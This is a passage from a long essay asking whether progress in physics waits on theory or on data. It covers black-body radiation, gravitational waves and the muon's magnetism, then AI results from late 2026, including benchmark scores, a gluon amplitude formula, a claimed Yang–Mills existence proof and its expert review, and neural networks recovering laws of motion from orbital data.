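These are famous cases, so averaging the waits would mean little. The last column is more useful than the length of the waits. Two of the waits lasted only months, and in both cases physicists already had everything they needed except the theory. As Gorringe (2026) recounts in *Precision Muon Physics*, experimenters found in 1947 that the electron's magnetism was about 0.1% stronger than Dirac's equation predicts, and Julian Schwinger calculated the excess as α/2π, or about 0.0012. Ten years later, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich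 took about four days to confirm with muons that the weak force violates mirror symmetry. Their accelerator had been running for years, but nobody had thought to use it for this test until Lee and Yang raised the question.

The wait for Bohr looks like 28 years of slow thinking, but most of it was a wait for data. Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light fit

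λ = 364.6 nanometres × n² ÷ (n² − 4)

with n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Niels Bohr explained the formula by letting the electron circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and he calculated Balmer's constant to within about 6% from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant. In 1885 nobody had measured any of those three numbers or knew that atoms have a nucleus. A perfect mathematician could have found the formula in 1885, as Balmer did, but would have had very little to explain it with. Once Ernest Rutherford had proposed the nucleus in 1911, Bohr needed only two years.

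Bose–Einstein condensation had to wait partly for an invention, although it looks like a case where theory waited for experiment, since the gas had to be colder than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Einstein published the principle behind the laser in 1917, but nobody built one until 1960, and physicists proposed using lasers to cool atoms only in 1975. Someone who had thought of these devices earlier might have saved decades without discovering any new law.

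### Black-body radiation

An object that absorbs all the light falling on it glows, when heated, with a mixture of colours that depends only on its temperature. Gustav Kirchhoff proved this around 1860 and urged physicists to find the formula. Experimenters in Berlin, who wanted a standard for comparing lamps, measured the glow from a small hole in a heated cavity. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed that the intensity at frequency ν and temperature T is proportional to

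ν³ × e^(−hν/kT)

in modern notation, where h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's. It fitted the measurements well, and in 1899 Max Planck thought he had derived it from the laws of heat.

On October 7, 1900, Heinrich Rubens visited Planck and told him about new measurements at much longer wavelengths, where the intensity rose in proportion to the temperature. Wien's formula does not allow this. Planck's derivation had used a quantity proportional to the energy, U, and the new data required U² instead. He tried the sum of the two, which led to

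ν³ ÷ (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

At high frequencies the −1 hardly matters, so the formula agrees with Wien's. At low frequencies the denominator is close to hν/kT, which makes the intensity proportional to T. At 1,500 kelvin, the two formulas differ by less than 1% at a wavelength of 2 micrometres, but at 51 micrometres, near the limit of what Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum could measure, Wien's gives only about a sixth of the right intensity.

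Planck presented the formula twelve days after the visit. Eight weeks later he derived it by assuming that energy comes in units of hν. The data he needed had arrived in October, and the theory took about ten more weeks. Planck's mistake of 1899 is a reason for caution about derivations, because he was an excellent theorist and had still derived the wrong formula from principles he thought were sound.

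Faster theory could still have helped a good deal here. By the 1870s physicists had Maxwell's equations and a theorem that heat spreads evenly over every kind of motion, which together imply that a warm oven contains infinite radiation. Nobody stated the contradiction clearly until 1905, so a better mathematician could have warned physicists some 30 years earlier that their laws were wrong. That year Einstein also argued that light comes in quanta, using only the range of frequencies where Wien's formula works. Experimenters had measured that range in the 1890s, so a better theorist might have reached quanta a few years before Planck.

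Knowing that the classical radiation formula gives an infinite energy would not have been enough to find the correct replacement. Wien's formula avoids the infinity, as Planck's does, and only measurements at long wavelengths could show that it fails. The value of Planck's constant, h, also had to come from data. Planck's fit gave a value about 1% below the modern one.

### Gravitational waves

Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses send out ripples in spacetime. For the next four decades theorists argued about whether the ripples were real or came from a poor choice of coordinates. In 1936 Einstein and Nathan Rosen thought they had proved that the waves could not exist, until a referee found a mistake. A simple argument persuaded most of the doubters in 1957. If a wave passes two beads on a rough rod, it moves them back and forth, and the friction warms the rod, so the wave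 must carry energy.

A perfect mathematician could have ended this dispute in 1916, but the detection would hardly have come any sooner. The first wave that LIGO recorded, on September 14, 2015, changed distances by one part in 10²¹, or about a 400th of the width of a proton over LIGO's four-kilometre arms. To measure this, physicists needed lasers and then decades of work on mirrors, vacuum and vibration. The first version of LIGO ran between 2002 and 2010 and detected no gravitational waves.

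Theorists, meanwhile, could not solve Einstein's equations for the merger of two black holes. They first tried on a computer in 1964, and for 40 years their programs broke down before the black holes had completed an orbit. Part of the difficulty was that the equations include conditions that must hold at every moment. Rounding errors violate these conditions slightly, and the violations grew until they ruined the calculation. In 2005 Frans Pretorius rewrote the equations with extra terms that shrink the violations as they appear, and cut the interiors of the black holes out of the grid. His program followed the last orbit, the merger and the settling of the final black hole. Two other groups succeeded with a different method within months.

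This was a pure theory bottleneck, since the equations had been complete since 1915, but it ended ten years before LIGO had a signal to interpret. Physicists could also have understood much of that signal without the simulations. While the black holes are still circling, the frequency f of the wave and its rate of increase f′ give a combination of their masses:

M = (c³/G) × [(5/96) × π^(−8/3) × f^(−11/3) × f′]^(3/5)

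For the 2015 signal, M is about 30 solar masses, which means the two objects together had at least 70 solar masses (before correcting for the expansion of the universe). They circled each other about 75 times a second, so they must have been only a few hundred kilometres apart, and only black holes are both that heavy and that small. A search that used no simulated merger detected the signal within minutes.

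By comparing the signal with the simulations, physicists found that black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses had merged into one of 62, and that gravitational waves had carried away the other three. If Pretorius had needed another 15 years, LIGO would still have detected the wave on the same day, but its physicists could not have properly tested general relativity in the merger itself until 2020.

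### The muon's magnetism

The muon behaves like a tiny bar magnet whose strength depends on a number g. Dirac's equation gives g = 2 exactly, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise g slightly. Physicists study the excess, a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. Undiscovered particles would contribute too. A heavy particle's effect grows with the square of the mass of the particle it acts on, so according to Gorringe the muon is about 43,000 times more sensitive to such effects than the electron.

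Experimenters measure a by storing muons in a magnetic ring. If g were exactly 2, a muon's spin would keep pointing along its path. Because g is a little larger, the spin gains on the direction of travel at a rate of

a × qB/m

where q is the muon's charge, m its mass and B the strength of the magnetic field. In the ring at Fermilab, near Chicago, the spin gains a full turn about 229,000 times a second. After six years of running, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) reported the final result in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. The title gives its uncertainty, 127 parts per billion.

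Theorists can calculate the electromagnetic part of a, which makes up more than 99.99% of it, to about one part per billion. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the strong force, mostly from a process in which a photon briefly turns into quarks and antiquarks. For decades nobody could calculate this contribution accurately from the equations. Theorists inferred it from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks, so their prediction of a depended partly on experiments.

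That prediction disagreed with the measured magnetism for about twenty years. When Fermilab published its first result in 2021, the gap stood at 4.2 standard deviations, and many physicists hoped that a new particle was responsible. Meanwhile a collaboration named after Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal had calculated the strong-force term directly. It used lattice calculations, in which a supercomputer solves the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. The answer came out higher than the collision data implied:

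| Source of the strong-force term | Value (in units of 10⁻¹¹) |
|---|---|
| Collision data, 2020 consensus | 6,931 ± 40 |
| Lattice calculations, 2025 consensus | 7,132 ± 61 |
| Latest calculation, more than 95% lattice | 7,151 ± 34 |

A 3% increase in this one term was enough to remove the conflict. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) presents the consensus prediction and reports no tension with experiment. The prediction's uncertainty is 530 parts per billion, about four times that of the measurement. The prediction it replaced had a smaller stated error but was less accurate.

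Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues (2024) calculated the latest value in *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%*, which Nature published in April 2026. They used a finer grid and took the remaining few percent of the value from collision data, in a range where the experiments agree. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) explain in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that the team kept its data multiplied by unknown random numbers until the analysis was finished, so nobody could steer the answer towards the measured one. The full prediction now has an uncertainty of 310 parts per billion and is half a standard deviation from the measurement.

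This is one of the best examples in physics of calculation replacing measurement, because the calculation took over a job that data had been doing and apparently did it better. The collision experiments disagree with one another. For the part of the term that lattice methods calculate most reliably, Boccaletti and colleagues differ from one older experiment by 6.2 standard deviations, from another by 3.5, and from a recent Russian one, CMD-3, by only 1.3. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2026), a different lattice group, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, calculated a smaller, related term and found a gap of 4.6 standard deviations from the collision data without CMD-3. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) describes the new puzzle of why the older experiments came out as they did.

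The calculation still needs a few measured quantities to fix the quark masses and the overall scale. It also took more than ten years, according to Penn State's *Particle thought to break physics followed rules all along* (2026). In a panel discussion published as *Physics, AI, and the future of discovery* (Córdova, Browning and colleagues, 2024), the MIT physicist Jesse Thaler estimated that lattice calculations of the strong force use 10% of all open supercomputing in the United States. One such calculation has also narrowed the uncertainty on the strength of the strong force to 0.5%, as CERN Courier reported in *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026).

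If theorists had been able to do this in 2006, when Brookhaven National Laboratory published its final measurement, they would not have spent about 15 years trying to explain a discrepancy that probably never existed. Physicists might also have had more trouble getting the Fermilab experiment approved, since the discrepancy was the main reason for building it.

Better theory would still help today. With a perfect calculation, the uncertainty in the comparison between theory and measurement would fall from about 39 to 14.5 (in units of 10⁻¹¹), the error of the measurements alone. The effect of a new particle shrinks with the square of its mass, so physicists could detect particles about √(39/14.5) ≈ 1.6 times heavier than they can now, without new data. They would probably need a collider to identify the particle, because many kinds could produce the same excess in this one number.

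### Attempts to count

Individual cases can support either side, so some people have tried to count scientific revolutions of each kind. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson divided them into those driven by new concepts and those driven by new tools. He wrote that a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool reveals new things that somebody then has to explain. He counted seven concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years (quantum mechanics and those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein) and about twenty tool-driven ones.

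Dyson's count was informal. He didn't list the twenty revolutions, and his totals depend on what he considered a revolution. One of his two main examples of a tool-driven revolution, the structure of DNA, is hard to classify. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling took their best-known X-ray photograph of DNA in May 1952, and James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double helix early the next year, largely from other people's data. X-rays made the discovery possible, but in the last few months Watson and Crick still needed an idea.

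Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics used a much larger sample for *Redefining the scientific method* (2024). He recorded how scientists made more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won a Nobel Prize in science and others from textbooks. Of the discoveries since 1900, 6% involved no observation, 23% no experiment and 17% no test of a hypothesis. He found that all of them depended on sophisticated methods or instruments, and he concludes that science advances mainly through new tools.

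The 6% comes closest to measuring what thought can do alone, but it is probably too low for physics. Nobel committees have been reluctant to reward theories before somebody confirms them. Einstein won for his law of the photoelectric effect, and Peter Higgs waited 49 years for his prize. A theory that no one can yet test is therefore less likely to enter the sample. The sample also omits long searches that found nothing, like those for proton decay, which makes instruments look more productive than they are.

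Krauss's finding that every discovery used sophisticated methods is also weaker evidence about what limits discovery than it seems. He counts statistical techniques among these methods, along with particle accelerators, so a better mathematician could supply some of them. And if every discovery needs both a tool and an idea, all discoveries will involve tools even if the idea always comes last. Garwin, Lederman and Weinrich needed an accelerator to show that muons violate mirror symmetry, but they had it years before they had a reason to look.

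## What AI has derived and proved in physics

Physicists waited about 15 years for an accurate enough calculation of the muon's magnetism, and 40 years for a simulation of merging black holes. By late 2026, AI systems were doing many research calculations in hours. Kagan-Kans mentions a Turkish physicist whose doctoral thesis took him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. In October he reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced its core in ten hours. The thesis or related papers might have been in Claude's training data, though, so a fair test needs problems with unpublished answers.

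### Fifty unpublished problems

Suvrat Raju built the test TheoPhysEval from unpublished results, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of its 50 problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which a specialist can do by extending known methods. Most contributors created problems by changing something in one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

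One problem is to work out when information starts to come out of a certain kind of black hole in four dimensions. Raju had co-written a published paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions. To solve the four-dimensional problem, an agent (an AI model with tools such as a code interpreter) has to find or remember that paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically near points where they break down. Raju needed about a day to solve it. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

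| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Web search made little difference, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. Each agent took the test only once, so score differences of three or four problems could be due to chance.

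Astra initially scored nearly 90%. When Raju's team gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its replies attributed the mistakes to the humans. The experts rechecked their work and found that Astra was right each time. Andreas Karch, a University of Texas physicist who had written one of the wrong answers, now uses Astra to check one of his old papers each day. He told Kagan-Kans that it produces comments on nearly all of them.

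Mistakes like these make low scores on other tests hard to interpret. If a tenth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%. Chandra and colleagues think their problems are harder on average than those in similar collections, yet the agents scored higher on them than on some of those collections. The researchers point to recent papers suggesting that some physics tests grade answers inaccurately.

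The problem that Astra missed, and that no other agent solved, was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. This is law-finding on a small scale, while most of the other problems involve deriving consequences from known equations. One problem is very little evidence that AI can derive results but can't find laws, and this one depends partly on a play on words.

### From single calculations to whole projects

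Before researchers can calculate an answer that can be checked, somebody has to construct a theory, choose a question about it, and turn that question into something that can be calculated. Chandra and colleagues report, only as an impression from their own experience, that agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard, and that when asked to suggest problems, agents concentrate on details that people find dull.

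*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested AI agents on whole projects. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks that require an agent to read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. The best of 26 setups passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%.

Task length explains some of the gap between 98% and 27%, because one serious mistake can spoil a project. But it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since ten steps that each succeed 98% of the time would all succeed about 82% of the time. The physicists who reviewed the agents' work blamed insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited intuition more than gaps in knowledge.

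Working out what follows from changed assumptions is also harder for most models than deriving a published result. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what would follow if the theoretical conditions were different. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the first set and between 19% and 74% of the second. The wide range on the second set suggests that this ability depends heavily on the model, so the best may soon do well at it.

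### A formula for gluons

In February 2026, AI helped find a formula that physicists had looked for without success. The formula concerns collisions of gluons. A gluon has positive helicity if its spin points along its direction of flight and negative helicity if it points the other way. Textbooks give an argument that, at the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity.

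The argument assumes that the gluons' momenta are not specially aligned. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study suspected that the amplitude was not zero for one particular alignment. They calculated it by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions were very long, and the number of terms grows extremely fast as gluons are added.

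According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours deriving the same formula and proving it. The physicists spent a week checking the result by hand. They also confirmed that it satisfies a standard rule for building large amplitudes from smaller ones.

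Johann Balmer found his formula for hydrogen in much the same way, from four measured colours. His numbers came from a laboratory, but the gluon expressions came from accepted equations, so a proof could replace further measurements. The special alignment is possible only if momenta are complex numbers or spacetime has two dimensions of time, so no collider can test the formula directly. Its value is to theorists, who often learn about a theory's structure from an unexpectedly simple formula.

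The choice of problem also helped. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette (*Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, 2026) that he had carefully picked a question that serious effort had failed to answer but that was clear enough to put to an AI. He wasn't sure how much time the AI had saved. The team might have found a trick the next day, he said, or "maybe we'd have never gotten it".

Physicists produced other results with AI during the year. Chandra and colleagues cite a proof by Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi about how grains jam together, and a proof that Veneziano's string formula meets a basic consistency condition at every mass level. They also cite a nine-loop calculation by Claude, in which each loop adds a layer of quantum corrections. Even so, they wrote in October that agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

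### Does quantum Yang–Mills theory exist?

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its AI had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists had used the theory successfully for about 50 years, but only through approximations and computer simulations. Nobody had shown that there is an exact theory behind them that obeys all the rules of relativity and quantum mechanics.

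The usual strategy for such a proof has four steps:

1. Replace spacetime with a grid of points a distance a apart, inside a finite box. Every quantity is then an ordinary, finite integral.
2. Make a smaller and smaller, adjusting the strength of the force, g, so that physical quantities stay the same.
3. Let the box grow without limit.
4. Prove that the predictions settle down to definite values, and that the resulting theory obeys the rules and describes particles that interact.

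In the second step, g has to shrink along with a. For gluons without quarks, it follows approximately

g² ≈ 7.2 ÷ ln(1/(aΛ))

where Λ sets the scale of the strong force. The force is therefore weak at short distances, a discovery for which David Gross, David Politzer and Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize. It makes the small-scale part of the problem manageable, but at larger distances the force becomes strong and the usual approximations fail.

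The existence of the theory is only half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, which means that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Gluons have no mass, but simulations show that they bind together into particles, the lightest of them nearly twice as heavy as a proton. For a small grid spacing, the mass should be roughly proportional to

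(1/a) × e^(−7.2/g²)

As with the BCS formula for superconductors, no number of ordinary corrections will reveal the answer.

OpenAI did not prove the mass gap, and the million-dollar prize is still unclaimed. Antipov (2026) connects the open question to the mass of the human body in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, a Russian explainer. The quarks in a proton account for only about 1% of its mass, and the rest comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons. Physicists can calculate this, but they can't derive it with full mathematical rigour.

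### What the committee found

OpenAI did not publish the proof at first. It asked Gross to assemble a group of experts, and he recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had helped found this branch of mathematics and, with Edward Witten, had written the official description of the Millennium problem. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physics blog, explains why such a group might be needed. Researchers had long disagreed about which assumptions would count as a solution, so solving the problem seemed to depend partly on convincing people.

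In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use.

On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

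Mathematicians have known for decades that a theory of particles that don't interact satisfies the standard rules for a quantum field theory. If a Lean theorem stated only that some theory satisfies those rules, the computer would accept a proof about this theory instead of Yang–Mills theory. The theorem also has to include conditions that only Yang–Mills theory meets, such as how its force weakens at short distances. Someone who knows the physics has to judge whether those conditions are the right ones.

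The same question comes up whenever an AI writes the Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that such code is valuable evidence once people have run certain tests on it. When the post appeared in November, nobody had run these tests systematically for the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October.

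Many researchers objected to the committee's decision to withhold the proof while checking it. In response, on November 25 the committee released everything else OpenAI had sent it, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article on the announcement, OpenAI's results extended beyond pure Yang–Mills theory to quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to the gluons, and to a unified theory meant to describe the Standard Model at very small distances.

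That last result drew the harshest criticism. OpenAI described it as a completion of the Standard Model, a description that a critic quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) called "simply fraudulent". The construction is based on SU(5) but lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. A unified theory also needs something to split its single force into the three that physicists observe, and the critic found nothing in the material that does this.

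If the critic is right about the contents, "completion of the Standard Model" is a poor description, even if the proof is sound. Even a complete SU(5) theory could be wrong about nature. Searches for proton decay have already ruled out the simplest version, and a proof that the theory exists wouldn't change those results.

### Why the proof changes few predictions

Physicists who simulate the strong force already follow the first two steps of the construction. They calculate on grids of several spacings and estimate the answer at zero spacing. In 2008 a team obtained the proton's mass this way with an error of about 4%, and the calculations that resolved the muon puzzle are far more precise. The existence proof supports the assumption that a definite answer exists, but it doesn't make the grids finer or the calculations faster.

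The 4 gravitons post suggests that a rigorous definition could settle disputed cases where physicists don't trust one another's approximations. The proof that Yang–Mills theory exists confirmed what nearly every physicist expected, so they would have learned more from a proof that it doesn't. In a 2021 paper, for example, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that a field resembling the Higgs field, with nothing else to interact with, stops interacting with itself as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. A theory of that kind can be a good approximation, but it can't hold at all distances.

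It also can't show which Yang–Mills theory describes the strong force. The equations work for any number N of quark "colours", the strong force's version of electric charge, from two upwards. Experimenters found N by letting electrons and positrons annihilate and comparing how often they produced quarks and how often muons. If the collisions have enough energy to make only the three lightest quarks, the ratio should be about

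N × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 2N/3

The fractions are the squares of the quarks' electric charges. The measured ratio is slightly more than 2, which fits N = 3. Theories with two or four colours are just as good mathematically.

Another AI-assisted result addresses a gap in the definition of the Standard Model. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* describes a candidate definition on a grid, or lattice, that the physicist Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist at the company, developed with GPT-6 Astra. Grid calculations work well for the strong force. The weak force is harder because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and the most natural way of putting a left-handed particle on a grid also produces an unwanted right-handed partner.

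Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger had found a way to remove the partner, but theorists still had to choose a phase, a kind of angle, consistently for every possible arrangement of the fields. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) reports that how to do this for the full Standard Model had been an open problem for more than 25 years. Craig had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case it had to cover, and Astra took the lead on the detailed proof.

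Craig and Astra divided the work much as Strominger's team and GPT-5.2 had. In both cases physicists supplied the question and much of the approach, and the AI did mathematics they had been unable to do. Neither result required new data because the physicists started from theories that already agreed with experiment, and they have no such theory of quantum gravity.

### A quantum theory of gravity credited to GPT-6 Astra

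On November 25, the day the committee released OpenAI's remaining proofs, a Stanford physicist named Chandrasekaran posted a paper claiming to turn general relativity into a quantum theory and to calculate the entropy of black holes. Chandrasekaran credited GPT-6 Astra in the acknowledgements. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman shared the paper, and it spread quickly online.

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replied the next day that Chandrasekaran is a serious physicist but that his paper doesn't come close to establishing such a theory. The paper uses canonical quantisation, which replaces the quantities in a classical theory with quantum operators. Unlike ordinary numbers, operators can give different results when multiplied in a different order, so the classical expression x²p could become x²p, xpx or px², and these can lead to different quantum theories. The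 resulting theory is also not guaranteed to look like general relativity at large scales.

Gravity adds another difficulty, because general relativity allows only states that meet certain conditions. In the quantum version, one of these conditions seems to imply that nothing ever changes, which physicists call the problem of time. Chandrasekaran avoids much of this by solving the conditions in the classical theory first and quantising what is left. Oppenheim thinks the classical part is sound, but it can be done in more than one way, and he expects different choices to give different quantum theories.

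Oppenheim then had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to canonical quantisation and check the paper against each:

| What the paper does | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Solves it | 1 (a minor one) |
| Sidesteps it | 7 |
| Assumes it away | 6 |
| Doesn't mention it | 7 |
| **Total** | **21** |

This count is weaker evidence than it looks. Oppenheim didn't check every detail of the agents' work, the categories are matters of judgement, and he is developing a rival theory of gravity himself. He makes a stronger case with three checks that he recommends for any candidate theory:

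- **Does it explain a black hole's entropy by counting microscopic states?** Strominger and Vafa did this in string theory for one special kind of black hole. Chandrasekaran uses an older argument that doesn't count states, and Oppenheim finds that one step assumes what it is meant to prove.
- **Does it have the symmetry of general relativity?** Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all his axioms.
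- **Does it turn into general relativity when quantum effects are small?** The argument in the paper relies on an energy operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

Oppenheim expects more false alarms because he thinks physics has nothing like Lean. This is too pessimistic about the part of the work that is mathematical. Whether any theory satisfies a given list of axioms is a mathematical question, and OpenAI's AI answered such a question for Yang–Mills theory. If an AI wrote down a quantum theory of gravity precisely enough, Lean could check a proof that the theory exists and a proof that it reduces to general relativity. The theory would then pass at least two of Oppenheim's three checks without any experiment.

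But neither Lean nor any comparable program can check whether a theory is true of the world. Experimenters had provided evidence that Yang–Mills theory is, decades before the proof. If AI systems proved two theories of quantum gravity consistent tomorrow, physicists would have no data comparable to the records of Mercury's orbit to help them choose between the two.

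## What AI has learned from data and how it helps experiments

The AI systems in those cases started from equations that physicists already accepted. Programs have also searched data for equations since the 1970s, when Pat Langley wrote one called BACON. It rediscovered Kepler's third law from a table of the planets' distances from the Sun (D) and the times they take to orbit it (P). When two quantities rose together, BACON divided one by the other, and when one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. D and P rise together, so it calculated D/P, which falls as D rises. It then multiplied D by D/P to get D²/P, which rises. Finally, it multiplied D/P by D²/P and got D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

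BACON needed only three steps because Langley had given it a table with two columns, both relevant. Astronomers had taken centuries to derive those columns from observations of lights moving across the sky. An assessment of any later program of this kind should consider how much of the discovery people had already made before the computer started.

### Equations from a swinging pendulum

Most later programs use symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data. A typical one works like this:

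1. Write many short random formulas from the measured variables, some numbers, and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine.
2. Calculate how well each formula fits the data.
3. Keep the best ones, change or combine parts of them at random, and return to step 2.
4. After a set time, list the most accurate formula of each length, so that a person can choose between accuracy and simplicity.

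In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University used this method on pendulums and on weights attached to springs. They wanted formulas for quantities that stay constant as the object moves, such as its energy. Many formulas are trivially constant (sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for any angle θ), so they kept only those that also predicted how changes in one variable relate to changes in another. The program found the energy formula even for a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion is chaotic.

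*Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (SforSingularity, 2009), on LessWrong, presented this result as early support for Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam and the falling apple. Silas Barta, another user, replied that anyone can get such results by giving a machine "89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis". Schmidt and Lipson had given their program positions and velocities instead of video. They had chosen heavy objects and short runs, so air resistance hardly mattered, and had told it to look for conserved quantities in a system where these are easy to find.

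Yudkowsky agreed with Barta that the result did not support his own claim about a superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". SforSingularity still had a point, since a person given the same columns of numbers might need years to find a conserved quantity by hand. The program searched much faster than a person could, but only after people had decided what to measure and what kind of formula to look for.

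### Newton's law from the solar system

In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from 30 years of data on the positions of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. They trained a neural network to reproduce the motions by learning the mass of each body and the force between each pair. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces, and it matched Newton's law.

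Lemos's team built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. The network therefore treated force as mass times acceleration and gave the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite forces. The team also assumed that the force law is the same everywhere and in every direction. The network only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, whereas Newton had to work out the laws of motion as well. The positions were also much cleaner than anything Newton had, because they came from a NASA database that calculates them from known gravity and fits them to observations.

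The same general approach has produced at least one modest discovery. In 2025, physicists at Emory University filmed plastic particles floating in an electrically charged gas and trained a network on their motion. The team assumed that three kinds of force act on each particle: drag, a force from its surroundings, and forces from the other particles. Theorists had supposed that a particle's charge grows in proportion to its size, but the forces the network inferred showed a more complicated relationship. The team needed both the network and a new experiment that tracked the particles in three dimensions to find this.

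### Accurate orbits from a nonsensical force law

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model would find Newton's law without such help. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

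They then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics. Someone who understands gravity should need only a few examples to work out the force on a planet, so they gave the model 1% of the true forces for orbits in our own solar system and let it predict the rest. It did badly. Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its answers for five different samples. Each sample gave a different formula, including these:

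| | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

A much simpler method recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers gave it each system's true masses, positions and velocities. The task was therefore possible with the right description of the system.

The strange formulas make the model look worse than it was, because symbolic regression has to return some formula. Cosines of cosines mean only that the model's answers followed no simple law. A more serious objection is that a planet's orbit around a much heavier star doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so the model could not have learned that mass from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model two true forces from every test system, which left only the distance to vary. They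 also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and got another wrong law.

They also trained models on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then had them reconstruct the board. The models often got squares wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They had learned just enough about the board to predict the next move. This suggests that the orbit model may likewise have learned only to continue an ellipse, which is enough to predict an undisturbed orbit.

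Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, confirmed this with a simpler set of orbits. The earlier model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the model could see:

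| Past positions the model could see | How well its internal activity encoded the force (R²) | How well it encoded the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The model fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it had a long memory, but calculated a force, as Newton would, when its memory was short. Its predictions were better with the long memory.

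This is a small case of underdetermination. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force describe the same orbits, so the data could not favour either, and the length of the model's memory acted as a prior. Liu and colleagues limited that memory to two positions, which built in the assumption that a planet's future depends only on its current position and velocity. That assumption is a large part of Newton's mechanics. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the network, which never produced an equation.

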